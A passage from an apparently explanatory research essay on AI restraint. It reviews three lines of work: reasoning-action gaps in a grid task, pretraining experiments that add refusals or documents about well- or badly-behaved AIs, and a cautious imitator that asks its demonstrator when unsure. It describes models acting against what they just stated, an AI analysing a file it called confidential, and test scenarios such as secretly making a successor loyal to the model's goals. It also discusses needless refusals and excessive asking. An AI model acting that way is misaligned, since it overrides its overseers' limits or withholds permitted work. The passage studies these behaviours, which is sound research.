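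$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[g(a')] - \mathbb{E}[g(a)]$$

where $a$ is the move it made, $g$ is the value of the square a move leads to, and the averages run over the places it might be. Suppose the model appears 90% sure that the way left is open. Getting through is worth 10, hitting a wall is worth 0, and going right is worth 4 in any case. Left is worth 9 on average, so if the model goes right, the gap is 5.

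The gap averaged 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to move at once and 0.268 when it reasoned first. The written reasoning evidently had some influence, because when the researchers inserted reasoning from a different decision, the model's choice tended to follow it. But the preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning trace. In traces where the model stated its choice, its preference had usually settled several hundred tokens before the statement. So any doubts in the second half of a trace may have little chance of changing the move.

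In three failures that Okcu and colleagues describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction, then chose that direction anyway. The average figures need some caution because the estimated values predicted only 45% of the model's moves in unfamiliar positions, so some of the measured gap could be error in the estimates. Moving round a grid also isn't restraint, though walking into a wall it had just reported is quite like GPT-5.4 analysing the file it had just described as confidential.

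### Putting caution into the pretraining text

In their survey, Wen and colleagues found no research on abstention at the pretraining stage. Two later projects changed the pretraining text and measured the result, which comes closer to testing whether missing text matters.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built models with 1.7 billion weights. They scored web pages for harmfulness and had a language model rewrite the less extreme harmful pages to explain the danger. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which one person asks for something harmful and the other politely declines and says why. The speakers have different names and jobs, such as student or teacher, so the text resembles a written record of people refusing. The researchers then turned the refusals into articles with a moral lesson, which they call moral education.

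All the models seemed safe after ordinary safety fine-tuning. Differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned them again on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety but undid much of the safety training. The table shows how often each model then complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Complied |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten harmful ones | 33.6% |
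| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral education | 20.0% |

Removing harmful text made matters slightly worse. A model trained without dangerous requests also sees no examples of people refusing them. Adding refusals lowered the rate by 8.5 points, and moral education then lowered it by another 5.1, so the figures don't support Maini and colleagues' claim that moral education brought the largest gain. Each row also adds to the one before, so moral education might have had a larger or smaller effect if it had been added first. The experiment gives good evidence that written refusals in pretraining text have a lasting effect, and weaker evidence that the moral lessons add much to them.

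A further measure brought the rate down to about 8%. The researchers inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful passages, so the model learned to predict the tag when a text was turning dangerous. Software can then drop the continuations most likely to lead to the tag. Using the tag only during fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%.

The paper is inconsistent about needless refusals. Its introduction mentions a modest increase, but its test on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects found no increase.

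Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether models learn how to behave from what people write about AI. They compared models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. They removed most text about AI from one training mixture. To two others, they added artificial news reports, research papers, stories and other documents, amounting to about 1% of the total. One set of documents shows AIs misbehaving, and the other shows AIs behaving well under pressure, often after considering the bad option and rejecting it for a stated reason.

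The test questions describe a situation and offer two actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the model's own goals. The researchers drew some questions from articles and wrote the artificial documents to match those questions. The other questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

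| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The textbook column matters most because it shows that the model hadn't just memorised the right answers to questions it had seen in another form. After both models had the same post-training and were told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose badly on 34% of article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. Adding a tenth as many documents at the end of training worked nearly as well. Scores on general tests of ability fell by two to four percentage points.

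Surprisingly, the model trained on extra misbehaviour did better after post-training than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away once a model represents it clearly.

The experiment didn't compare documents that give the AI's reasons with documents that only report its choice, so we can't tell how much the rejected option and the stated reason contributed. Choosing between two written actions is also much easier than stopping halfway through a task. All the documents are about AIs. The experiment shows that a small share of text about restraint can change how a model expects an AI to behave, but it doesn't show that the gaps in what people write about themselves caused the problem.

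### An imitator that asks when it isn't sure

With added text, whether the model holds back at the right moment depends on training. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) instead builds caution into the rule an imitation learner uses to choose its actions.

Their imitator keeps a list of possible models of the demonstrator. Each has a weight, which rises when the model predicts the demonstrator's choices well. The imitator takes a model seriously if its weight is at least a small fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action $a$ the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and uses whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator:

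$$P(a) = \min_{\pi} \pi(a), \qquad P(\text{ask}) = 1 - \sum_a P(a)$$

If the factory machine stops with an unfamiliar noise, the imitator may have two equally credible models of what the operator would do.

| | Restart | Leave it | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% | – |
| Model B | 20% | 80% | – |
| Ordinary clone (average) | 55% | 45% | – |
| Cautious imitator | 20% | 10% | 70% |

The clone averages the two models, which hides their disagreement, and restarts the machine more often than not. The imitator acts only as far as both models agree and otherwise leaves the decision to the operator. If it asks and the operator restarts the machine, the odds in favour of model A go up by a factor of 4.5 (0.9 divided by 0.2). After four restarts in a row, the odds are about 410 to 1. With $\alpha$ set at 1%, the imitator then drops model B, copies model A and stops asking.

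The imitator might drop the right model by bad luck. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of this ever happening is at most $\alpha$ divided by the right model's starting weight, which here is 0.01/0.5, or 2%. A smaller $\alpha$ is safer but makes the imitator ask more questions. With $\alpha$ at 0.01%, it would need seven restarts in a row before it dropped model B.

Only the demonstrator's own choices change the weights, so the imitator avoids the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe.

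Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator began with about half a million possible models of the agent's habits. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client ever left. The theory suggests that most of these requests came early. The imitator asked for help in 1.5% of all steps, but only about three-eighths of steps involved a client wanting a restaurant, and the rest required no decision. It therefore asked about roughly 4% of real decisions.

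The guaranteed limit is far weaker. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$, $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of possible actions and $w$ the starting weight of the right model, then on average

$$\sum_t \theta_t^3 \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

The sum is finite, so the questions must become rarer, though they may never stop. With the restaurant example's settings and equal starting weights, the right-hand side is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, which is too large to help anyone decide how many people to hire to answer the questions.

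A second theorem concerns disasters. If an event is extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, it remains unlikely with the imitator in charge, provided the right model has stayed on the list. This is attractive for restraint because the imitator doesn't have to learn why the demonstrator never does something. It only needs a credible model in which she never does it. However, the bound on the imitator's risk falls slowly as the demonstrator's own risk falls.

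It also depends on two conditions that are hard to meet. First, the list must include the right model of the demonstrator, and Cohen and colleagues accept that a computer model will never match a real person exactly. Second, the same action must have the same effect whoever takes it. The warning lamp breaks the second condition because the camera couldn't see it, so only the operator's restarts are always safe. Every credible model would eventually give the same 80% chance that she restarts the machine, so the imitator would stop asking and behave like the ordinary clone.

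The rule can also make the imitator ask too often, a fault similar to needless refusal. Any disagreement about what the demonstrator would do can trigger a question, however little it matters. If one model assigns 90% probability to "Hello" and 10% to "Hi", and another assigns the reverse, the imitator will stop and ask four times in five. A language model that asked about 4% of its tokens would interrupt a 300-token email 12 times.

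A developer could apply the rule only to actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting files or sending money, and use a few separately trained models instead of a complete list. Cohen and colleagues mention a similar 2019 experiment by Menda and colleagues, which returned control to the demonstrator when several imitators disagreed enough. This made the learner more robust. But imitators trained on the same records will share the same gaps, and may agree with one another about a case where the person would have stopped.
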